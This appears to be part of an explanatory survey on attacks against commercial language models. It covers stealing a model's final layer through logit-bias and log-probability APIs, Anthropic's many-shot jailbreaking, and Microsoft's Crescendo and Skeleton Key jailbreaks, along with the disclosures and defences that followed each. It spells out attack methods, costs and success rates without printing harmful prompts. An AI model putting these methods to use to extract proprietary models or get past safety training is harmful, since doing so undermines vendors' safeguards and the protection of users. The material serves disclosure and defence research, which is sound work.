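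The attack depends on the vocabulary being much larger than the hidden dimension. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so for each prompt it computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

### Finding the width

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows why. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts then give these results:

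| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

For prompt B, the fourth logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 5. An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that C's logits equal B's minus A's. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A's and B's logits, because its hidden vector has only two numbers. The outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

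With a real model, the attacker collects the logits for more than h random prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix Q, one column per prompt. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Q = W · H

Q has at most h independent columns. It has exactly h when W and H each have as many independent directions as possible, which is nearly always the case in practice.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard method for counting these directions. It factors Q into U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ lists singular values that measure how strongly Q extends in each direction. For the toy model they are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0, so there are two directions. In a real model, rounding makes the values that should be zero tiny instead, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in the list.

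Carlini and colleagues first tested this on six open models whose hidden dimensions were public. Five of the estimates were within one of the true value. The sixth, for GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768. At the model's normal numerical precision, its hidden vectors spanned only 757 dimensions, so the method had measured the number of dimensions the model used in practice.

### Recovering the layer

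The same calculation also gives a version of W. Multiplying both sides of the decomposition by V gives

U · Σ = Q · V = W · (H · V)

The attacker can compute U · Σ, which equals the secret matrix W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G = H · V. The researchers call this recovering the layer "up to symmetries".

Logits alone can't remove this uncertainty. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would change the rows to (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (4, −1). Prompt A's hidden vector would become (0.5, 2), but its logits would still be (1, 2, 3, 0). Carlini and colleagues proved that real transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have the same ambiguity. A vendor could rotate the hidden vectors and adjust every layer to match without customers seeing any difference.

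An attacker might also be able to narrow down G using the limited precision of stored parameters. Vendors often store each parameter in only 4 or 8 bits, which allows few possible values, so perhaps only one G would make every entry of W an allowed value. Finding that G is computationally very hard in general, though some cases might be easier.

The attack stops at the final layer because earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which do more than multiply and add. The output of these steps may not stay within a small number of directions, so counting directions reveals nothing about the layer behind them. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method.

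The final layer is also only a small part of the model. In the smallest LLaMA model, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, and nobody could run a copy of the model from that 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but it reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, and it might help with other attacks.

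### Reading scores the API did not show

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit bias option, which let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers used it, for example, to ban a word or to restrict answers to "yes" and "no".

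An attacker could use it to push any token into the top five. Suppose R is the token that would normally come first, and the attacker adds a large bias B to another token, i. The API now returns log-probabilities for both. The bias changes the total inside the logarithm, but that total is still the same for both tokens, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For prompt B in the toy model, the fourth token has the highest logit, 5, and the second token has a logit of 1. Adding a bias of 10 raises the second token's logit to 11. The API then reports log-probabilities of about −0.004 for the second token and −6.004 for the fourth. Subtracting the bias from their difference of 6 gives −4, which matches the difference between the original logits, 1 − 5.

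Each query could cover four new tokens plus R. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker needed about 25,000 queries to get every logit for one prompt, and had to repeat this for more than h prompts. Finding only the width took far fewer queries, because it required logits for slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The team also reduced the number of queries by using the bias to make a model repeat one token several times. Each repetition lengthened the prompt, so one query gave results for several prompts.

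Weakening the two options would not have been enough. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1 or 0. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the hidden token's probability. This attack recovered about 6 bits of precision per logit, compared with 23 for the main method, but still needed only one query per logit.

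### The tests on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models. It confirmed that the width was exactly right each time:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
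| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106, a chat version | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers copied the whole layer only from Ada and Babbage. They did not copy it from the other three models, in order to protect those models' weights. The headline estimate of under $2,000 is for the Instruct version, and copying the layer from the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

To check the copies, the team calculated the best possible G and compared the result with OpenAI's real weights. The typical error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. For comparison, a matrix of random starting values was off by about 0.02 in the earlier tests on open models.

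The paper also lists Google's PaLM 2 as vulnerable, but it has no measurements for that model. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but the five OpenAI models were the only commercial ones they had advance permission to attack.

### From an old idea to a private report

The team gives its timeline in a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models' APIs. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them.

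The team gave vendors the usual 90 days before publishing. Google then changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month. Unlike the teams that reported jailbreaks in 2023, they could tell vendors exactly what made the attack possible, and each vendor could remove it without retraining a model. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

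OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and the team agreed. It published the widths of the other three models, which OpenAI had retired by then. The researchers also destroyed the data they had extracted. They later found that they could use the same kind of data to tell which of two common normalisation methods a model uses. They confirmed this on Ada and Babbage but could not test the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted that data.

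### The number comes out anyway

Within days, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California published nearly the same attack, which they had discovered independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, which OpenAI had wanted to keep private, at about 4,096 and the cost of such an attack at under $1,000.

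The team had collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities between 1 and 19 February, shortly before OpenAI changed its API. The API could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware, so the team left two of the top five tokens unbiased in each query. The gap between those two showed which version of the probabilities the API had returned.

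The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated the model's width at 4,096 (2¹²), the nearest power of two below that range. They reasoned that faulty outputs could only make a model look wider, and that developers traditionally choose powers of two. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

The measurement supports an upper limit of roughly 4,650 on the model's width, and 4,096 is an informed guess that assumes the width is a power of two. That assumption is weaker than the measurement, because OpenAI had confirmed a width of 1,536 for Babbage-002 and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 or 6,656, none of which are powers of two. Finlayson and colleagues also tested a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than Carlini and colleagues did, and OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the 4,096 figure.

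Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw that vendors needed to address, but Finlayson and colleagues thought it did little harm and that vendors might reasonably leave it open, because customers could use it to check what they were paying for. Each model's outputs lie in their own set of directions, which can be used to identify the model. If a model's answers change but the directions stay the same, the vendor may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the directions change too, the final layer has changed. The same check could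 catch a company that secretly sells access to someone else's open model.

### The restriction and its cost

Google and OpenAI limited customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt.

The restriction blocks the subtraction method because the attacker no longer sees the log-probabilities of the tokens that the bias raised. The vulnerability remains because W still has far fewer columns than rows. An attacker can still use logit bias alone and observe which token the model chooses.

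In the toy model, the second token trails the top token by 4. Suppose the attacker knows only that the gap is between 0 and 10. The second token wins with a bias of 5, loses with 2.5 and 3.75, and wins again with 4.375. After these four queries, the attacker knows the gap is between 3.75 and 4.375, and each further query halves the range.

Without log-probabilities, the attack takes more queries because each answer reveals only which token scored highest. The best method Carlini and colleagues found for this case tests many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the subtraction method. They estimated that the overall cost rises about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues, using a simpler search, estimated that collecting enough data to identify the output directions of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $16,400 without log-probabilities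 and $512 with them. A well-funded competitor could afford either sum, though the extra queries give the vendor more opportunity to notice the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues pointed out another limit. Once someone has found and published a model's output directions, others can reconstruct the full probabilities for a new prompt from only about h of them, because those determine the rest. They estimated that, with log-probabilities, this would cut the work from at least 20,000 queries per prompt to about 800. Searches without log-probabilities would also need fewer queries.

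Removing logit bias entirely would have been safer, but researchers and developers use it to control the form of an answer, block unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), for example, adapts a model by learning a fixed set of biases, without changing its weights. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop their attack and preserve some of these uses.

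Most customers could keep whichever option they needed under the restriction. It mainly hurt outsiders who wanted a model's full probabilities, including the auditors Finlayson and colleagues hoped to help. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a more detailed signature for identifying models, but extracting that signature requires log-probabilities. According to the paper, OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that offered them, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

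### What is still exposed

Vendors' restrictions now vary by model and service. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) cites documentation showing that OpenAI gives no log-probabilities for GPT-5 and Anthropic gives none for any model. Microsoft's Azure service gives them for the top five tokens on OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own chat API and Google's Gemini give them for the top 20. The 2025 paper describes Google's restrictions differently, so a developer needs to check the current documentation for each model.

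Attackers can still recover hidden probabilities by requesting log-probabilities and applying logit bias in separate queries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to do this with OpenAI's API. The attacker reads the top token's log-probability in one query, then searches for the smallest bias that makes another token rank first. These two numbers give that token's log-probability. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries used in the original attack, but that this kind of search can still recover the logits.

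Boyle and colleagues looked for a defence that would let vendors keep showing logits. Adding fresh random noise to each answer fails because an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the results. In their tests, this noise stopped giving good protection after about 40 repetitions. Multiplying the logits by random amounts made the model's answers much worse and still didn't hide its width. Sorting the noise to match the order of the logits backfired, because the noise alone then revealed the width. Their preferred method reshapes the logits, then adds noise that depends on the hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away by repeating the prompt. The method withstood every attack they tried, but it slightly alters the scores.

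Logit bias can also leak information that log-probabilities never contain. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the original attack recovers only the differences between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes how to recover the missing number from rounding errors. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two, so computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones.

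In one example, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. A bias of 2 raises the first to 32, and a bias very slightly above 4 should raise the second just above 32. But the numbers a computer can store above 32 are too widely spaced to represent the difference, so it rounds the second to 32 and the tokens tie. If both logits start 0.125 lower, the totals stay below 32, where the spacing is finer, and the second token wins. Without the biases, both cases give identical probabilities, but with them the chosen token can differ.

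Chen and Gong used this effect, together with an ordinary search for the differences, to recover the complete final layer of a tiny open model, again up to an unknown G. The model had 512 tokens and a width of 64, and the attack took at least 1.37 million token choices. They also recovered individual logits through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running models. They ran all of these tests on their own machines, so it is unknown whether any commercial API has the flaw.

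A simple fix for this leak is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which makes the missing number disappear. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they had exploited and changed none of 9,216 choices made under random biases. In October 2026 they were preparing reports for the three programs' maintainers.

Recovering more than the layer's general shape still takes a very large number of queries. The signature proposed in 2025 uses a finer geometric detail, the high-dimensional ellipse that a model's outputs form. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), finding that ellipse through a typical API takes on the order of the width cubed in queries. For a width of 4,096, the cube is about 69 billion.

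The scores can also reveal details of the input. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed open models a picture and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They could often tell the sphere's material and size from the highest logits for the one-word answer, although the question mentioned neither. An application that shares these scores with other people may therefore disclose more about a user's picture than the answer does.

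Restricting access to a model's logits does much less to stop a competitor from copying its abilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to solve school maths problems, then tried to transfer that skill to a copy of the model that hadn't had this training. Training the copy on the top logits transferred 12% of the improvement, training it on all the logits transferred 56%, and training it on the trained model's written solutions transferred 96%. A vendor that hides every logit can therefore still expose most of a skill through the model's written output, which helps explain why some vendors also conceal their models' reasoning.

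## Why did Anthropic publish many-shot jailbreaking, and what followed?

On 2 April 2024, Anthropic published an attack it called many-shot jailbreaking, which worked on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real one at the end. After a few invented conversations the models usually still refused, but after a few hundred they often answered.

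Unlike the university teams of 2023, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in its own product as well as in its competitors'. It told other developers privately before publishing, but did not say how much notice it gave them. In its experiments, extra training forced attackers to use longer prompts but did not stop them. Later researchers had more success with training, though only on a small model. In tests published in 2026, the attack worked about 10% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

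### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate that word without being asked. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each example a shot.

A model can pick up bad behaviour in the same way. After a long run of conversations in which the assistant always complies, the most likely continuation is another compliant answer. Alignment training pushes the model towards refusing, and a few examples rarely outweigh that training. Researchers had already described versions of the attack with a few examples in 2023, and longer context windows made room for hundreds. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and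 a year later some held a million or more.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied the effect inside two small open models. As they increased the number of examples before the same harmful request from 1 to 16, the models' internal representation of the request moved steadily away from those of harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. Using a mathematical approximation, they argue that each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning. If so, the attack resembles the one by Qi and colleagues, who removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. However, many-shot jailbreaking needs no fine-tuning service, and its effect does not last beyond the prompt.

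### The 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on one of their three tasks. They left out Google's models, which did not report the probabilities they needed. The tasks were:

- harmful requests in four categories, such as deception and discrimination
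- yes-or-no questions meant to reveal traits such as psychopathy (the task for all five models)
- harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults

A model without safety training wrote most of the example answers. The prompts contained up to 256 examples, but those for harmful requests had at most 205, or nearly 70,000 tokens.

The researchers measured success in two ways. They had Claude 2.0 judge whether each answer was a refusal or potentially harmful, and its judgements matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. They also measured the probability a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can reveal a change even while the model still refuses nearly every time.

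The first measure gave these rates of harmful answers from Claude 2.0:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack worked more easily on the other tasks. About eight examples made Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and about 128 were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answer to almost every personality question. These rates do not measure how useful the harmful answers were. Souly and colleagues found that some apparently successful jailbreaks of GPT-4 produced nothing an attacker could use.

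A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code and a public set of 200 harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best of the other attacks previously tried on Claude 2.0 had succeeded on 2%.

Two other results suggested that the attack would be hard to filter. The examples could be about different subjects from the final request, as long as they were varied. Changing the labels that mark who is speaking did not weaken the attack either. When the researchers replaced "user" and "assistant" with "banana" and "orange", the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the old ones within a few examples. A filter that checked only for the usual labels would therefore miss many versions of the attack.

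### The power law

The probability of a harmful answer rose in a regular way as the researchers added examples. Anil and colleagues describe it with a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls, and K is the floor it approaches.

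As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that C is 10, α is 0.5, K is 0 and the harmful answer is a single word:

| Examples (n) | 10 · n^(−0.5) | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the middle column. A vendor that tested only one or four examples would see almost no harmful answers and might conclude that the model was safe. The vendor could instead fit the curve to results from short prompts and estimate how long a prompt would need to be to succeed. For answers of a paragraph or more, the formula describes the trend but not the success rate, because any exact wording is very unlikely.

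Results on six ordinary tests, including trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve as the researchers added correct examples. This suggests that the attack relies on the general ability to learn from a prompt, which vendors want to keep. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples on many tasks, so jailbreaking them took fewer examples.

### What training changed, and what it left alone

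Ordinary alignment training raised C but did not reduce α. In the illustration, doubling C to 20 cuts the probability at 256 examples from 54% to 29%. An attacker can get back to 54% with 1,024 examples, four times as many. If training had brought α close to zero, adding examples would barely have raised the probability. Raising K would also have helped, because a floor of 5 would keep the probability below 0.7% however long the prompt was.

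The team then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer. In tests with longer prompts, C rose again but α barely changed.

For a model with a fixed context window, raising C far enough could make the attack require a longer prompt than the model accepts. Anil and colleagues doubted that this defense would last, because combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed. Vendors were also making context windows longer.

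Anthropic acknowledged that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. But customers could then no longer give a model a whole book or a large body of code, which was the reason for lengthening the window. The limit would also have to be very low to stop every version of the attack. Llama 2's window held only 4,096 tokens, yet the model still failed the personality test, whose questions and answers are short.

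### How Anthropic told other developers

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and confidentially shared the details with many researchers at universities and competing companies. According to the later conference version of the paper by Anil and colleagues, the team also held a disclosure meeting with many language model providers after discovering how well the attack worked, and presented its findings on mitigations there.

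Anthropic did not state when it discovered the attack, when the meeting took place or how long the other companies had before publication, so outsiders cannot compare the notice period with the usual 90 days. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name the companies or report their replies. It said it had put mitigations on its own systems but did not specify which ones.

Some indirect evidence suggests that other developers responded. *PANDAS* (2025), a study of a stronger version of the attack, tested five open models released after Anthropic's announcement and reports that some had received safety training against long-context attacks. It also found that adding examples did not always make the attack more successful, and suggests this training as a possible reason.

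AI companies have since used a shared channel for at least one such report. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes an attack that tries many variations of a request until one works. Before publishing, the researchers told other leading developers about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They also found that adding many-shot examples let the attack reach the same success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster.

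### Was Anthropic right to publish?

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted more researchers to work on a fix, because its own attempts had shown the problem was difficult. It wanted AI companies to get used to sharing such findings openly. It thought others would soon discover the attack, since the method was simple and researchers had already published shorter versions. Finally, it did not think the models of the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", but future ones might. It therefore preferred to find and fix such flaws early.

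Anil and colleagues accepted that malicious users could easily adopt the attack once it was published, but judged that the benefits of disclosure outweighed this risk for the time being. Withholding the prompts would have done little to reduce the risk because a description is enough for someone to try the attack, as with the translation attack on GPT-4.

The basic version of the jailbreak required API access, since ordinary chat websites did not let users insert an invented history. The attacker also needed hundreds of harmful answers to use as examples, and the easiest source was an open model without safeguards. Someone with such a model could ask it the final question directly, so the jailbreak was useful mainly when the commercial model could provide information that the open one could not. The open model's answers could still serve as examples in that case, because varied examples on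 other subjects worked.

Anthropic's strongest reason for publishing was that others would soon find the attack, because this did not depend on how dangerous the models were. Its argument about catastrophic risk was a judgement of its own and its competitors' products, and applied only to the models of 2024. A company that found an equally simple attack on a much more capable model could not rely on the risk argument, and would have more reason to give other vendors long notice and to confirm that they had acted before it published.

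It is harder to establish whether publication led to faster fixes. The companies that Anthropic had briefed could already start work on fixes, so publication mainly helped academics and smaller developers. Outside researchers later developed new defences and stronger attacks. *PANDAS*, for example, used 64 examples to achieve attack success rates above 60% on one small open model.

### From 61% to 2%

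Anthropic had more success changing the prompt than changing the model. It described methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it, and reported that one of them cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

In that case, the researchers attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 examples. The defence added a warning before the prompt that it might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. The researchers also tried putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, but this reduced the attack's success rate only to 54%.

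The test used 256 harmful questions, so a 2% success rate means about five still got harmful answers. Anil and colleagues say in one place that these questions came from the deception category and in another that they came from all four categories. The second description fits better, since earlier tests with the same number of examples had a success rate of 73% for deception and an average of about 59% across the four categories.

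The 2% figure applies to one model and one form of the attack. It does not show how well the defence would work against someone who knew about the warning and wrote a prompt to counter it, or who combined the attack with another jailbreak. It also does not measure whether attaching a warning to every prompt would make a model refuse harmless requests, which the researchers left to future work. Anthropic did not report deploying this particular defence, so the figure may not match the attack's success rate on its live service.

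### Later defences

In 2025, one of the original researchers got a better result from training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The first, which they assumed the company running the model would apply, was to remove the official user and assistant labels from anything a user typed, so attackers would have to invent their own. The second was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples, which included attacks with both official and invented labels, each followed by a proper response.

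The fine-tuning greatly flattened the curve, and in some tests removed the slope. With 48 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the original model responded appropriately to 56% of requests in one test set, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned model to 98%. With 48 examples of insults, fine-tuning raised the share from 4% to 100%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their use of invented labels in the training data.

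The researchers tried an even more effective form of training but abandoned it because it also trained the model on the harmful answers inside the attack prompts. They considered the risk of teaching the model to misbehave too great.

Fine-tuning made the model slightly but measurably worse in ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned from harmless examples just as well. But in long everyday conversations, two AI judges preferred the original's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time.

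The result may not carry over to large commercial models. Ackerman and Panickssery used a context window of 8,192 tokens. They also suspected that removing the labels worked so well partly because small models interpret invented labels poorly. For one set of harmful requests, they estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the window they used, but far below the million tokens that some models accept.

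Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no training. The company running the model adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after everything the user has written. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the example at the beginning of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The effect of position may help explain why, in the 2024 results, a warning with a reminder at the end worked much better than refusals at the beginning, which did little.

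In Chen and colleagues' tests, the added example had little effect on ordinary use. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, compared with 9.0% before. However, they tested their defence against attacks that other people had designed before it existed. An attacker who knows that every prompt will end with the same refusal might find a way to make the model ignore it.

### How well does the attack work on newer models?

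Chen and colleagues also measured the attack without their defence:

| Model | Success rate without the defence | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many examples were used to get the success rates on Llama and Qwen, so those rates allow only a rough comparison between models. In a separate test with 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Both rates rose as the prompts grew longer.

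The four larger models resisted the attack much better than Claude 2.0 had in 2024, but the studies used different requests and judges, so the rates are not directly comparable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how well the attack works on the leading models of late 2026.

The harmful examples in the 2024 study averaged about 340 tokens, so a modern million-token context window could hold more than 2,900 of them. Low success rates at 256 examples therefore don't rule out higher rates in much longer prompts.

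Very long prompts may also weaken refusals without any harmful examples. *An Empirical Study of Long-Context Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Repeated examples, and even random filler text, could get past a model's safeguards. Learning from examples can't easily explain why random text works, and a filter that searches for harmful conversations would not detect such text.

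By 2026, many-shot jailbreaking was also far from the most effective conversation-based attack. Microsoft researchers had disclosed Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several messages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

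## What did Microsoft disclose about Crescendo and Skeleton Key?

In 2024 Microsoft published two jailbreaks that its own staff had found. Both worked on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Microsoft published Crescendo on 2 April, the same day as many-shot jailbreaking came out. The attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards a forbidden request over several messages. Skeleton Key followed on 26 June. The attacker persuades the model to answer every request, adding a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing them.

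Microsoft told other vendors about both attacks before publishing, as Anthropic had done with many-shot jailbreaking. It also updated its Copilot assistants. It published detailed tests of Crescendo but very little data on Skeleton Key. For both, it recommended filters that it offers to customers of its Azure cloud service.

### How Crescendo works

Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, was helping the Microsoft team that attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses. He and Microsoft researcher Ronen Eldan compared notes and realised they had both coaxed GPT-4 from an innocent question to a forbidden answer. Russinovich then spent the Christmas holidays trying this by hand on the other leading models, and it worked on all of them, as he recalled in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024).

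In a Crescendo attack, the attacker asks a general question about a subject, asks for more about one point in the answer, and then gets the model to extend or rewrite its own text. Most of the messages only refer to what the model has already written, so nearly all the harmful content is in the model's answers. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the attacker has to invent the whole conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

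They measured the effect on Llama 2 70B with a short sequence that ended in a paragraph containing a swear word. The first request was about swearing in general, the second was about the word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". Llama's refusals usually began with "I" and its compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two openings to estimate how likely it was to comply:

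| Requests sent | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, with the third naming the word | Less than 1% |

The last row shows how much the attack's success depended on the attacker not naming the word. When the researchers removed the most influential sentence from the model's previous answer, the chance of compliance still rose to nearly 100%. The attack did not rely on any single sentence, so blocking one would not have stopped it.

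A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a Crescendo attack, because a question about history, a follow-up, and a request to rewrite something are each harmless without the rest of the conversation. Keyword matching is also little help if the attacker never uses the flagged words.

### What the Crescendo tests found

Russinovich and colleagues wrote 15 tasks that AI companies' rules prohibit, covering illegal activities, self-harm, misinformation, pornography, profanity, sexism, hate speech and violence. They first tried ten of the tasks by hand on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B, with up to four attempts each. Their results table shows success in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and model, all except a drug recipe on Gemini Ultra. Elsewhere, though, they describe Claude 2 as completely resistant to one of the sexual tasks, so the true count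 may be slightly lower.

In two cases, Crescendo overcame Gemini Pro's training and got it to write the forbidden text, but a filter on Google's chat service caught it. The researchers confirmed this by using the API without the filter.

The researchers then automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation. GPT-4 writes each message after reading the target model's last answer. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times. Each attempt lasts at most ten rounds, and the team made ten attempts per task. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and a second GPT-4 check corrected cases where the first judgment found that an answer completed the task but did not mark it a success because the content was harmful.

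In ten attempts per task, the program completed every task at least twice on GPT-4, at least six times on Gemini Pro, and at least once on Claude 3 Opus. It failed on one task with GPT-3.5 and two with Llama 2 70B, although the researchers had already completed those two Llama tasks by hand. They had also sent each task ten times as a plain request. Llama refused them all, but Claude 3 carried out one task and Gemini Pro four, so not every success was due to the attack.

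Russinovich and colleagues revised the paper twice, and the USENIX Security conference accepted it for 2025. The later version compares Crescendo with many-shot jailbreaking and other attacks on two public sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Requests and target | Crescendo, average success | Crescendo, worked at least once | Many-shot, average success | Many-shot, worked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
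| 50 from AdvBench, GPT-4 | 56.2% | 98% | 37.0% | 86% |
| 50 from AdvBench, Gemini Pro | 82.6% | 100% | 35.4% | 88% |
| 100 from HarmBench, GPT-4 | 63.2% | 91% | 38.9% | 70% |

The "at least once" columns are closer to what a patient attacker would experience, but they depend heavily on the number of attempts. Souly and colleagues criticised the AdvBench set for repeating similar requests.

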